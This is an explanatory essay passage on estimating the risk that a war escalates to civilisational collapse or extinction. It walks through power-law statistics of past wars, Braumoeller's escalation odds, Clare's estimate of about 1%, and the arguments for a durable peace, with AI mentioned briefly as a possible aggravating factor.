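# The risk that a war escalates to the end of civilisation, and what new weapons from AI add to it

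## How a war could end civilisation: the terms and the basic calculation

Most wars kill thousands of people and stay within one region. A few have killed tens of millions, and any war carries some chance of growing further than its leaders intended. Scholars of global catastrophe worry that a future war will be worse than any on record and cause organised society to fail across most of the world. They estimate that risk from the statistics of past wars and from the forecasts of people who study nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence complicates both methods because it may change why states fight, how leaders decide in a crisis and which weapons they use. Published estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they use similar names for different events.

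The usual threshold for calling a conflict a war comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to list every war since 1816. Its *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) counts fighting as a war only if organised armed forces engage in sustained combat and at least 1,000 combatants die in it within twelve months. These battle deaths exclude civilians. The Second World War caused almost 17 million battle deaths but killed about 66 million people in all, according to *Great power war*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers still use battle deaths because counts of military deaths tend to be more reliable, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*.

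A great-power war is one in which the armed forces of two of the world's strongest states fight each other directly. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought one with each other.

### Four levels of severity

A war the size of the Second World War seems to be the lowest of the four levels that matter here. That war killed about 3% of the people then alive. Rebuilding cost trillions of today's dollars, but intact economies remained to pay for it, and organised society carried on.

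A "nuclear catastrophe", by the most common definition, need not end civilisation. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used that definition, at least 10 million deaths caused by nuclear weapons, in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. They surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate geopolitical forecasts. The threshold counts both soldiers and civilians, and is less than a sixth of the Second World War's death toll. A nuclear exchange between two neighbouring countries could pass it while most of the world's governments, farms and factories kept working.

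A war would end civilisation if it made organised society fail across most of the world, whether or not the survivors could one day rebuild it. No death count defines this outcome, and the share of people killed is a poor guide to it. Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed about 9.5% of humanity over two decades without bringing down organised society across most of the world. Paraguay may have lost a quarter of its population in the war of 1864–70 but survived as a state. Modern societies could be more fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a breakdown in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable. If Rees is right, a war could end civilisation while directly killing a smaller share of humanity than the Mongols did.

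An extinction-level war kills everyone, including people in Arctic settlements, on remote islands and in countries that took no part in the fighting. This makes extinction a far stricter test than collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the research and concluded that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

Estimates for these levels are easy to confuse, but they differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause human extinction by then. Quoting the 4% as the risk that nuclear war "wipes us out" therefore overstates the group's estimate more than fiftyfold, a larger gap than most disagreements between experts.

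Studies use similar labels for very different events. The tournament's organisers used "nuclear catastrophic risk" for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. Williams and colleagues, several of them from the same institute, set the threshold for a "nuclear catastrophe" at about 10 million deaths. The earlier surveys in their table also differ. One asked about any use of nuclear weapons in combat, another asked about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, and the periods covered ranged from a few years to most of a century. Estimates for other kinds of disaster have the same problem. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of extreme disasters. Some concerned extinction, some the collapse of civilisation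 and some a lesser catastrophe, while others did not specify how bad the event would be.

An older and rougher survey shows that estimates of the risk from war in general also depend heavily on the threshold chosen. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference about the combined death toll of all wars before 2100. Their median probabilities were 98% for at least a million dead, 30% for at least a billion and 4% for human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating these figures with caution.

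### What the record of past wars looks like

The Correlates of War list contains 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. The median war caused about 8,000 battle deaths, and the mean was 334,000.

A gap this large between median and mean indicates a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but still common enough to make up most of the total. The 95 wars on the list caused roughly 32 million battle deaths (the mean multiplied by 95), and the Second World War alone accounts for more than half of them. Without it, the mean drops to about 160,000. By contrast, adding the tallest man who ever lived to a group of 95 people would hardly change their average height.

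Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights kept their current average but had a distribution with a tail like that of wars. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, ten thousand would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people one by one could record a long run of tiny heights before meeting a giant who changed their estimate of the average. Similarly, a long run of small wars is weak evidence that a huge one cannot happen.

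Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, rechecked the list against the project's own rules and found that more than 30% of the 95 wars needed a correction to at least one key entry: whether the war took place, who fought, who started it or how it ended. These corrections matter a good deal for research on why wars begin, but less for the heavy tail, which depends on a handful of enormous wars whose existence nobody disputes.

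The list also omits civil wars, which are more common than wars between states but much smaller on average. Clauset and colleagues count 191 civil wars since 1946, averaging about 21,000 battle deaths each, and 38 wars between states, averaging about 93,000.

Many researchers describe the tail of the distribution with a power law. In a power law, multiplying the size of a war by a fixed factor always divides the chance of exceeding that size by the same amount. As a formula:

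P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^a

Here X is the number of battle deaths in a war, m is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and x is any size above m. The tail exponent a sets how fast the chance falls as size grows, and a lower value means a heavier tail.

For wars between states, Clauset sets m at 7,061 battle deaths, a level that 51 of the 95 wars reached, and the tail exponent is about 0.53. (Clauset reports 1.53 because he uses the exponent for the chance of a war of exactly a given size, which is one higher than the exponent for the chance of exceeding that size. Both conventions are common, and confusing them makes large wars look far rarer than the data imply.) With an exponent of 0.53, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of about 3.4 when the size increases tenfold. With an exponent of 2, it would fall by a factor of 100.

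With an exponent below 1, the formula has no finite average. The recorded average of 334,000 therefore describes only the wars that happened to occur, and one more giant war could change it greatly.

A power law also has no upper limit, which makes it risky to extrapolate. 80,000 Hours suggests that a war killing 800 million people is about three times more likely than one killing eight billion, which is roughly the ratio Clauset's exponent gives for a tenfold increase in deaths. The power law fits wars well up to the largest in the data, which had 17 million battle deaths, but eight billion is more than 400 times that. The 95 wars in the data are not enough to establish whether the line continues beyond 17 million, bends down or stops.

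### The basic calculation

The yearly risk of a war at any level of severity is the product of two numbers:

yearly risk = (wars that start per year) × (chance that a war, once begun, reaches that level)

Between 1823 and 2003, a new war between states began every 1.91 years on average, or about 0.5 wars a year. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated that a war which has passed 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War, as reported in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war* (2019). Multiplying these figures gives about a 1% risk each year of starting a war on that scale. The calculation for a more severe war uses the same rate of new wars but a smaller chance of reaching that severity.

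When the level is the end of civilisation, researchers call the product the background risk. This is the chance per year, with today's weapons and politics, that a war ends civilisation.

The calculation counts a border war between two small states and a clash between two nuclear powers as one start each, though their chances of ending civilisation differ enormously. It also leaves out how a small war becomes a large one. Clauset and colleagues find that large wars mostly became large through escalation, rather than by beginning with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of the fighting past a point that one of the combatants considers significant.

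No war has ever ended civilisation, so we can't calculate the chance of it from how often it has happened. One way to estimate it is to extend the power law far beyond the data. The other is to break the path into steps and multiply their probabilities. The steps are that two nuclear powers start fighting, one of them uses a nuclear weapon, the exchange spreads to cities, and society fails as a result. Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened.

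This makes the reasoning visible, but the answer is very sensitive to the guesses. If each of four steps has a one in ten chance, the overall chance is one in 10,000. If each has a three in ten chance, which few people could confidently tell apart from one in ten, the overall chance is about one in 120. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and whose estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

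Small yearly risks add up over time. If the risk each year is r, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Over the past 500 years there have been about two great-power wars per century, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one new great-power war within a long lifetime of 80 years is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. 80,000 Hours, which gives this example, calls it a very simple model and doubts that the risk is constant. The 80% is the chance that such a war starts. The chance that one starts and ends civilisation is smaller, because it also depends on how likely the war is to escalate that far.

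### Where a new technology enters, and three views of the risk

A technology can change how often wars start, how far they escalate, and how many people the available weapons can kill. Escalation and the deadliness of weapons both affect the chance that a war reaches a given level of severity, but reducing them takes different measures. For example, a hotline between two capitals may stop a war from escalating, but it does not reduce the yield of a warhead. The same technology can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power war rarer but its worst outcome far worse. AI could affect all three factors. A state might attack early because it fears a rival's lead in AI, automated systems might speed up the fighting until people lose control of it, and AI might help to design deadlier weapons.

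Researchers who accept this arithmetic still disagree about its inputs, and they hold three broad views. On the constant-risk view, the chance of a major war has not changed since 1945, and a war that starts small can grow without any known limit. On the durable-peace view, nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions have brought a lasting drop in the frequency of major war, and the danger to civilisation is much smaller than the record of earlier wars implies. Others hold that new weapons, including those that AI may bring, make past wars a poor guide to how many people the next great war could kill.

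## The case that any war can grow without limit

On the constant-risk view, a world war starts the way other wars do, over a border or an assassination, and keeps growing because nobody stops it. Its proponents think the next war between states could grow the same way, and that the peace among great powers since 1945 is too short to show otherwise. Their evidence is mostly statistical, and the oldest of it comes from the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson.

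### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British pacifist and pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, collected records of what he called deadly quarrels, from single murders to the world wars, and looked for regularities in them. He claimed that the sizes of wars between states from 1820 to 1945 follow a power law, a pattern researchers now call Richardson's law. His tail exponent for wars was about 0.5, close to the 0.53 that Clauset later found with nearly sixty more years of data. Richardson also claimed that wars start at random at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A new war would then be as likely one year after the last one began as ten years after.

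Richardson's law makes small wars useful as evidence about large ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that one formula gives the likelihood of both, so no statistical boundary separates an ordinary war from a catastrophic one. Two world wars are too few to estimate the chance of a third from them alone. But if they are the upper end of a pattern that dozens of smaller wars also follow, the smaller wars can help estimate the curve that gives the odds of a world war. Most of the numbers below depend on world wars fitting that pattern.

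### Clauset's test of the long peace

Richardson's data ended in 1945, just as what scholars call the long peace began. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether the relative calm since then could be luck.

He used a stationary model, in which the rules that produce wars never change. He kept the real starting years of the 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, but gave each war a new size picked at random from the 95 real sizes. The same size could be picked more than once, so a simulated history might contain three wars the size of the Second World War, or none. He repeated this many times to produce histories in which the risk was constant by design, and could then count how many included a lull like the real one.

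Clauset calls a war large if it falls in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars started between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those started from 1914 onwards. Only five started between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Yet about 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, while only about 11% contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–39. The era of the world wars is therefore more likely to need a special explanation than the calmer period after it.

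Taken at face value, this means the chance of a very large war has not changed. If so, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one such war every 161 years.

He also asked how much longer the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. If large wars keep starting once every 12.8 years, it would have to last about another hundred years. Even if no large war had started after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

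Clauset's test cannot yet show either that the risk of large wars stayed the same or that it fell. Large wars started half as often after 1939 as before, but the test would need another century of data to distinguish a real halving from luck. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, though he thinks the data rule out a dramatic change. The test is also only weak evidence about wars between great powers, because a war can count as large with a six-hundredth of the Second World War's battle deaths.

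Clauset counts wars and deaths in absolute numbers. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because population has grown so fast in the last 200 years. He objects that this assumes every extra person anywhere adds equally to violence everywhere, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. His objection seems fair when the question is how often wars reach a given death toll. Someone asking about their own chance of dying in a war would still want the per-person figure, which Clauset agrees has fallen.

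He cannot explain why the pattern held while trade, technology and the number of states changed so much. He suggests it could be a coincidence, in which Europe grew more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the changes roughly cancelled out. If so, the world total stayed steady despite a real change among the European powers, and that sort of change matters most for the risk of a world war.

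The model can also produce wars far larger than any on record. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, an interview with Clauset from 2018, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. The power-law formula gives nearly the same answer by hand:

1. About 54% of wars (51 of 95) reach 7,061 battle deaths, where the power law begins.
2. The chance that one of these reaches a billion is (7,061 / 1,000,000,000)^0.53, or about 0.19%.
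3. Multiplying the two gives about one war in 1,000.
4. With a new war every 1.91 years, the average wait is about 1,900 years. The median of a random wait is 69% of its average, which is about 1,300 years.

A median wait of 1,339 years means a chance of about 5% per century, or 0.05% per year. Clauset thinks a war of this size would probably end modern civilisation, so this is the closest figure his model gives for the background risk.

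The estimated median wait of 1,339 years is very uncertain. Nautilus gives a range from under 400 years to about 11,000, and describes the lower end as a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years. But if the risk is constant, a median wait of 1,339 years implies about a 19% chance within 400 years. The range therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the curve itself.

Clauset warns against using any of these numbers as predictions. He points out that a median wait of 1,339 years fits badly with the distant past, since humans fought for far longer than that without a war killing a billion people. He concludes that the rules of conflict must have changed before the last 200 years. Part of the reason is that the world population did not reach a billion until about 1800, and the power law does not account for the limit that population puts on the size of a war.

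### Why the average of past wars is too low

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the former options trader Nassim Taleb built the limit into their method in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Their list is much broader than the Correlates of War because it includes civilian deaths, civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. About nine in ten of the conflicts date from after 1500, most likely because many earlier ones left no record.

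To compare conflicts across two thousand years, Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of about 7.2 billion. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, so it counts as 390 million deaths. The Second World War counts as 228 million. Figures as old as the rebellion's are unreliable, and Cirillo and Taleb say its real toll could be ten times smaller.

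They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the larger conflicts and got a tail exponent of about 0.63 for scaled deaths and 0.67 for raw deaths. Taleb and Cirillo later reported 0.53 for scaled deaths in a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

These exponents, like Clauset's, are below 1, so the average size of a conflict looks infinite. With an exponent of 0.63, a conflict ten times larger is only 4.3 times less likely. Conflicts ten times larger contribute about 2.3 times as much to the expected number of deaths, and those a hundred times larger contribute more than five times as much, so the total keeps growing as larger conflicts are included.

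In reality the total has to settle, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb handle this with a change of scale:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here Y is the number of deaths in a conflict, L is the death toll of the smallest conflict included, H is the world population and Z is the converted number. The conversion barely changes the death toll of any modern war. The Second World War's 228 million becomes about 231 million, while 3.6 billion deaths, half the world's population, would become about 5 billion. Z rises towards infinity as Y approaches H, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary unbounded curve to the converted numbers. They then convert the curve back into real deaths, where it stops at 7.2 billion and has a finite average.

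They call this average the shadow mean because it can't be seen in the record of past wars. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the scaled count, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio ranges from about 1.9 to 2.9, depending on the smallest conflict included, and Taleb's later chapter puts it between three and four. The shadow mean is higher because the curve allows for giant wars that have not happened.

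The evidence for a heavy tail holds up well when conflicts are missing from the data or death tolls are uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb created 100,000 samples by randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and the tail exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. Picking death tolls at random between historians' lowest and highest estimates also made almost no difference.

The shadow mean is more sensitive to the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb report similar results for any ceiling between six and nine billion deaths. But their conversion barely changes the curve until deaths approach the billions, so it assumes that a war killing a billion people is about as likely as the power law implies. If wars stop growing for some reason other than running out of people, the ceiling and the shadow mean are both lower.

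The same data are why they think a long peace proves little. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths started 93 years apart on average, and the typical gap differed from that average by 114 years. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, about half of all gaps will last 60 years or more, so 60 years without one is weak evidence that anything has changed. The evidence of change is somewhat stronger for great-power wars alone. At the old rate of 2% a year, the chance of no new one between 1945 and 2022 was 0.98^77, or about 21%, so such a long gap would take some luck but would not be very surprising.

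*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, compares belief in the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The comparison seems too harsh, because the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 was a reason to expect the pattern of war to change then, apart from the calm that followed. Cirillo and Taleb themselves make a weaker claim, that present data count neither for nor against a lasting change.

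### Why wars keep growing

A power law describes how often wars reach a given size, but it doesn't explain why they grow that large. Braumoeller offered an explanation in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He told the Mershon Center that leaders hate to lose wars, so they keep deciding to continue. Each decision seems reasonable, and perhaps reversible, when they make it. In his account, catastrophic wars result from "a series of decisions by people who don't want to stop fighting", so a world war can happen without anyone intending it.

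Braumoeller concluded that chance is the only difference between a small war and a very large one. The power law alone does not establish this, since large and small wars could have different causes and still fit the same curve. Tracking how wars change as they are fought would give better evidence.

Clauset and colleagues used yearly death counts from conflicts between 1946 and 2008 to calculate how many times deadlier each year of fighting was than the year before. They found a 10% chance that a war roughly doubles in intensity from one year to the next, and a 1% chance that it grows tenfold or more. Large falls in intensity were about as common as large rises.

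Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained as likely to escalate further however large they had become. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country may run short of people to fight, and that rebels have less capacity than governments to keep expanding a war. States can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and call on allies.

Clauset and colleagues found no general tendency for violence to fade as a war goes on. This fits Braumoeller's account better than a common theory of how wars end, which holds that fighting teaches each side how strong the other is, so the two sides should gradually find terms they can both accept and the violence should fade. Clauset and colleagues think part of the reason it doesn't may be that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain, which gives both a reason to fight on even when they agree about who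 is stronger.

Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars to see whether escalation could reproduce the historical record. Simulations without escalation produced no interstate wars as large as the real ones. When wars could escalate, their sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution fairly close to the record. To match the largest wars as well, the researchers had to start each war at 20 times the size of a typical civil war and let its intensity change twice a year.

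The evidence on wars between states is thin, however. The yearly data cover only 22 of them, none of them a world war, and only 18 lasted long enough to show any change from one year to the next. For the simulations, Clauset and colleagues had to use the pattern of yearly changes from civil wars. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they call unrestrained escalation a "plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law, which seems about as much as the data can support.

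### Braumoeller's odds

Braumoeller also estimated how large a war is likely to become once it has passed 1,000 battle deaths:

| Battle deaths | For comparison | Chance per war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | About the toll of the First World War | 1 in 100 |
| 30 million | Nearly twice the toll of the Second World War | 1 in 200 |
| 8 billion | Everyone now alive | At least 3 in 10,000 |

He wrote that he had briefly considered ending the chapter with "We're all going to die" and leaving it there. (The 2% chance of matching the First World War that the Mershon Center reports seems to measure deaths relative to the population of the countries at war, so it doesn't contradict the 1 in 100 here.)

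The odds imply a tail exponent, which is the logarithm of the fall in probability divided by the logarithm of the rise in size. Between 10 million and 8 billion deaths, the size rises 800-fold and the chance falls 33-fold:

a = ln(33) / ln(800) ≈ 0.52

The exponent is 0.50 when calculated starting from 30 million. It is 0.63 between 10 and 30 million, but the difference is probably due to rounding, since an exponent of 0.5 would put the chance at 30 million at 1 in 173, which rounds to 1 in 200.

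With an exponent of 0.5, the chance that a war reaches a given size falls with the square root of that size, so a war 100 times larger is only ten times less likely. This is why the constant-risk view gives alarming results. A war that kills everyone is 267 times larger than one with 30 million battle deaths, but on Braumoeller's figures it is only about 17 times less likely.

Braumoeller's other results fit the same curve. He put the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, at least 70 million people, at 13% per century. An exponent of 0.5 gives each war a 1 in 300 chance of reaching that size, or about 15% per century if there are 50 wars. Clauset's curve gives each war a 3.3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion deaths, almost exactly Braumoeller's figure. But both men used the Correlates of War data, so their agreement mainly confirms their arithmetic.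 Cirillo and Taleb's slightly higher exponents are better support because they come from a different and much longer list of wars.

### From Braumoeller's odds to a 1% chance of extinction

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power war, used these odds to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war in the 77 years then left before 2100. He made one estimate under the constant-risk view and another under the durable-peace view, then combined the two.

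On the constant-risk view, a new war starts every two years, which makes 38.5 wars in 77 years. Braumoeller's 3 in 10,000 is the chance that a war kills 8 billion combatants. A war that killed everyone would kill a great many civilians, so it would need fewer battle deaths than that. Clare allowed for this by doubling the chance to 6 in 10,000. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the chance is the same as lowering the bar to 2 billion battle deaths, with three civilians dying for every combatant. That is close to the proportion in the Second World War. The chance of at least one such war is then:

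1 − (1 − 0.0006)^38.5 ≈ 2.3%

For the durable-peace view, Clare assumed that wars start 80% less often and that each is half as likely to lead to human extinction. This gives an expected 7.7 wars, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of leading to extinction, for a total risk of about 0.23%.

He gave the constant-risk view a weight of 35% and the durable-peace view 65%, after adjusting his initial judgement for the decades without a great-power war.

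| | Constant-risk view | Durable-peace view |
|---|---|---|
| Wars before 2100 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance that a war kills everyone | 6 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such war | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| Weight | 35% | 65% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.80% | 0.15% |

The two contributions add up to 0.95%, which Clare rounded to 1%. Using the same approach, he estimated about an 8% chance of a war with roughly twice the battle deaths of the Second World War.

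More than four-fifths of the 1% comes from the constant-risk view, although Clare thought that view less likely to be right. The estimate would be 2.3% for someone certain of that view and a tenth of that for someone certain of the durable-peace view. The gap depends on the 80% and 50% reductions, which are Clare's judgements about how much safer a durable peace would be. The allowance for civilian deaths is also a judgement. If one civilian died for every combatant, the chance per war would rise by about 40% instead of doubling.

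The calculation also assumes that wars start independently of one another and that every war has the same chance of growing, whoever is fighting. Clare found the second assumption hard to accept, because he would worry far more about a border clash between China and India than about one between Belize and Guatemala. An average over all wars can still be right if the mix of combatants stays the same. It will be too low if more of the coming wars involve great powers, and too high if nuclear-armed states take more care than others to keep their clashes small.

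The largest assumption is that the power law still holds for wars with billions of deaths. Other heavy-tailed curves also fit the wars on record, and some of them make giant wars much rarer. Even if the power law holds, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in its exponent. Clauset's exponent is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. Changing it by one standard error, to 0.60 or 0.46, makes a war with 8 billion deaths 2.7 times less or more likely, respectively.

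Clare called the extrapolation a strong assumption. He found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have kept escalating until everyone was dead, and asked under what circumstances it would have killed every farmer in Australia. His later estimate ranges from 0.05% to 2%.

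## The case that the risk is far smaller

Clare reached 1% by combining the number of wars he expected before 2100 with the chance that a war escalates until it kills everyone. Sceptics think both estimates are too high. They argue that the strongest states fight each other less than they used to, that giant wars are rarer than a power law implies, and that a war would stop long before it killed everyone.

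### Why major wars may have become rarer

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the durable-peace view famous with *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Azar Gat's *Is War Declining* (2019) dates the change to the century after 1815, much earlier than most people would, and reports that industrialising countries then fought each other about a third as often as before. The three longest periods without a war between modern great powers are 1815 to 1854, 1871 to 1914, and 1945 to the present. Nuclear weapons can't explain the first two periods because they didn't exist yet. Democracy can't fully explain those periods either, because Austria and Prussia, which were not democracies, also fought far less than they had in the eighteenth century.

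Gat, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, thinks industry was the main cause of the decline in war. When wealth was more or less fixed, one state could grow much richer only at another's expense. Industrial growth has since raised wealth per person 30 to 50 times, and trade lets a country profit from places it doesn't rule. He thinks peace has become more profitable, but that war doesn't take a larger share of lives and wealth than it used to. Since 1945, nuclear weapons and the spread of liberal democracy have given states further reasons to avoid war.

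The two world wars are an obvious difficulty for this theory. Gat answers that the great powers went back to protecting their markets and closing off their empires, until Germany and Japan felt they had to conquer territory of their own. That seems a fair explanation, but it means the peace lasts only while trade stays open. Open trade may not be enough either, since world trade was at a record high just before the First World War ended 43 years of peace. Gat himself worries about China and Russia, which take part in world trade without being democracies.

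The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving two countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. They credited the growth of trade between the United States and China with a cut of 27%. Clare suspects that these figures are too high, because countries that trade a lot also tend to be rich and democratic, which makes the effect of trade hard to isolate. Even if the figures are right, a cut of a third is much smaller than the 80% he assumed for the durable-peace view. Shared membership of international organisations has a smaller effect than trade. Democracies almost never fight each other, but this offers little reassurance because the most likely great-power wars involve China or Russia.

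The case therefore rests mainly on nuclear deterrence. The political scientist Greg Cashman reviewed the research and found wide agreement that two nuclear-armed states are much less likely to go to war with each other, though they still start crises and smaller clashes. India and Pakistan did fight a small war in 1999. If nuclear-armed states usually keep their clashes small, escalation depends on who is fighting. That counts against Braumoeller's model, which gives every war the same chance of growing.

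### Gaps in the record

Braumoeller looked for a decline in how often states use force and found none. He counted clashes in which both sides fired, and adjusted for the number of pairs of states close enough or powerful enough to fight. By that measure the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early nineteenth century, apart from the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about its level in the late 1800s.

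Braumoeller's early figures come from very few countries. Before 1920, the Correlates of War project counted a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and formal diplomatic relations with both Britain and France. In 1816, 23 states qualified, all of them European except the United States and Turkey. China did not appear until after the Opium Wars. A list with looser rules has 135 states for 1816. Europe had also just come out of two decades of general war and was entering a period that people at the time thought remarkably peaceful. Braumoeller was in effect comparing a calm part of the world in the nineteenth century with the whole world in the twentieth, which could have hidden a real decline.

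This objection is a good one, but correcting the list helps the durable-peace view less than one might expect. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) uses a revised list that adds about 100 wars, including three between Britain and Afghanistan. The list, which includes civil wars, contains 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945, or 2.8 a year, and 212 that began between 1946 and 2007, or 3.4 a year. Spagat and van Weezel accept that wars have not become less frequent, but argue that they have become smaller relative to the world's population.

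Their test is simple enough to do by hand. Two of the 362 earlier wars killed at least 499 soldiers per 100,000 people then alive, the level of the First World War. If nothing changed after 1945, each later war had a 2 in 362 chance of being that deadly, and the chance that none of them was is:

(1 − 2/362)^212 ≈ 31%

So the absence of another war on that scale would not be surprising. Spagat and van Weezel repeated the calculation for every smaller size of war, and the probability never fell below 5%, the level below which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. When they moved the dividing line from 1945 to 1950, the probability often fell below 5% and sometimes below 1%.

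Moving the line matters because it puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier, more violent period. The eight largest wars relative to population all fall in that period. Choosing a date after seeing the data makes a change look more certain than it is. Spagat and van Weezel cite two studies that used a statistical method to choose the date. Both found evidence for a change in 1950, but one found at least as strong a case for 1912 and the other for 1965. Because the data are consistent with a change before both world wars or two decades after the second, they are weak evidence for any particular explanation of the change.

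The result also depends on dividing deaths by world population. Spagat and van Weezel accept Braumoeller's point that raw death counts matter for judging how prone people are to war. For the end of civilisation, the share of humanity killed seems the better measure, since a number of deaths that would have ruined the world of 1816 might be survivable now. The evidence on that measure leans towards a decline, though it is weaker for wars between states alone, probably because there are so few of them. Spagat and van Weezel agree that nobody has enough data to draw a strong conclusion about wars as large as the First World War.

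### What 77 years of peace are worth

Clare tried to work out how far the long peace should change someone's mind. He first asked what he would have believed had he not known about it, and settled on 65% for the constant-risk view and 35% for the durable-peace view. On the constant-risk view, a great-power war has a 2% chance of starting each year. On the durable-peace view the chance is 80% lower, or 0.4%. Bayes' rule then gives the new credences:

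1. The chance of 77 peaceful years is 0.98^77, or about 21%, if the risk is constant, and 0.996^77, or about 73%, if the peace is durable.
2. Multiplying each by its starting credence gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137 and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257.
3. The new credence in constant risk is 0.137 / (0.137 + 0.257), or about 35%.

The two views have swapped places, yet the forecast is still grim. Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one great-power war is 79% on the constant-risk view and 27% on the durable-peace view. Weighting them by the new credences gives:

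0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 45%

Lowering the starting credence in constant risk from 80% to 40% would reduce the final chance of war only from 55% to 35%. The assumed size of the decline matters at least as much. If a durable peace had cut the yearly risk by 95% instead of 80%, the same calculation would give about 29%.

A bigger problem is that Clare's calculation counts all 77 years since 1945 as peaceful. Chinese and American troops fought each other in the Korean War, which ended in 1953, and Clare himself describes it as the last war between great powers. A record of one war in 77 years has a probability of about 33% under constant risk and 23% under durable peace, so it slightly favours constant risk. This raises the credence in constant risk from 65% to 73% and puts the chance of another great-power war before 2100 at about 65%.

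Starting the count in 1953 instead gives a credence of 38%, close to Clare's, but starting when a war ends biases the count towards peace. One could also argue that China was not yet a great power in 1950, though that is debatable. Either way, the update from 65% to 35% depends on how one classifies a single war, so it deserves little weight.

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which introduced this work, Clare wrote that he used to give more credence to a sudden and lasting decline in major war. In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, higher than the roughly 22% his calculation implies for the same period.

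### Whether the curve bends

Even if wars start as often as ever, the danger could be much smaller than Braumoeller's odds imply, because those odds assume that a power law holds far beyond the largest war in the data. Clauset, whose work supports the constant-risk view, also helped to show how little the data can justify that assumption. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to surnames. The power law clearly beat every alternative for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

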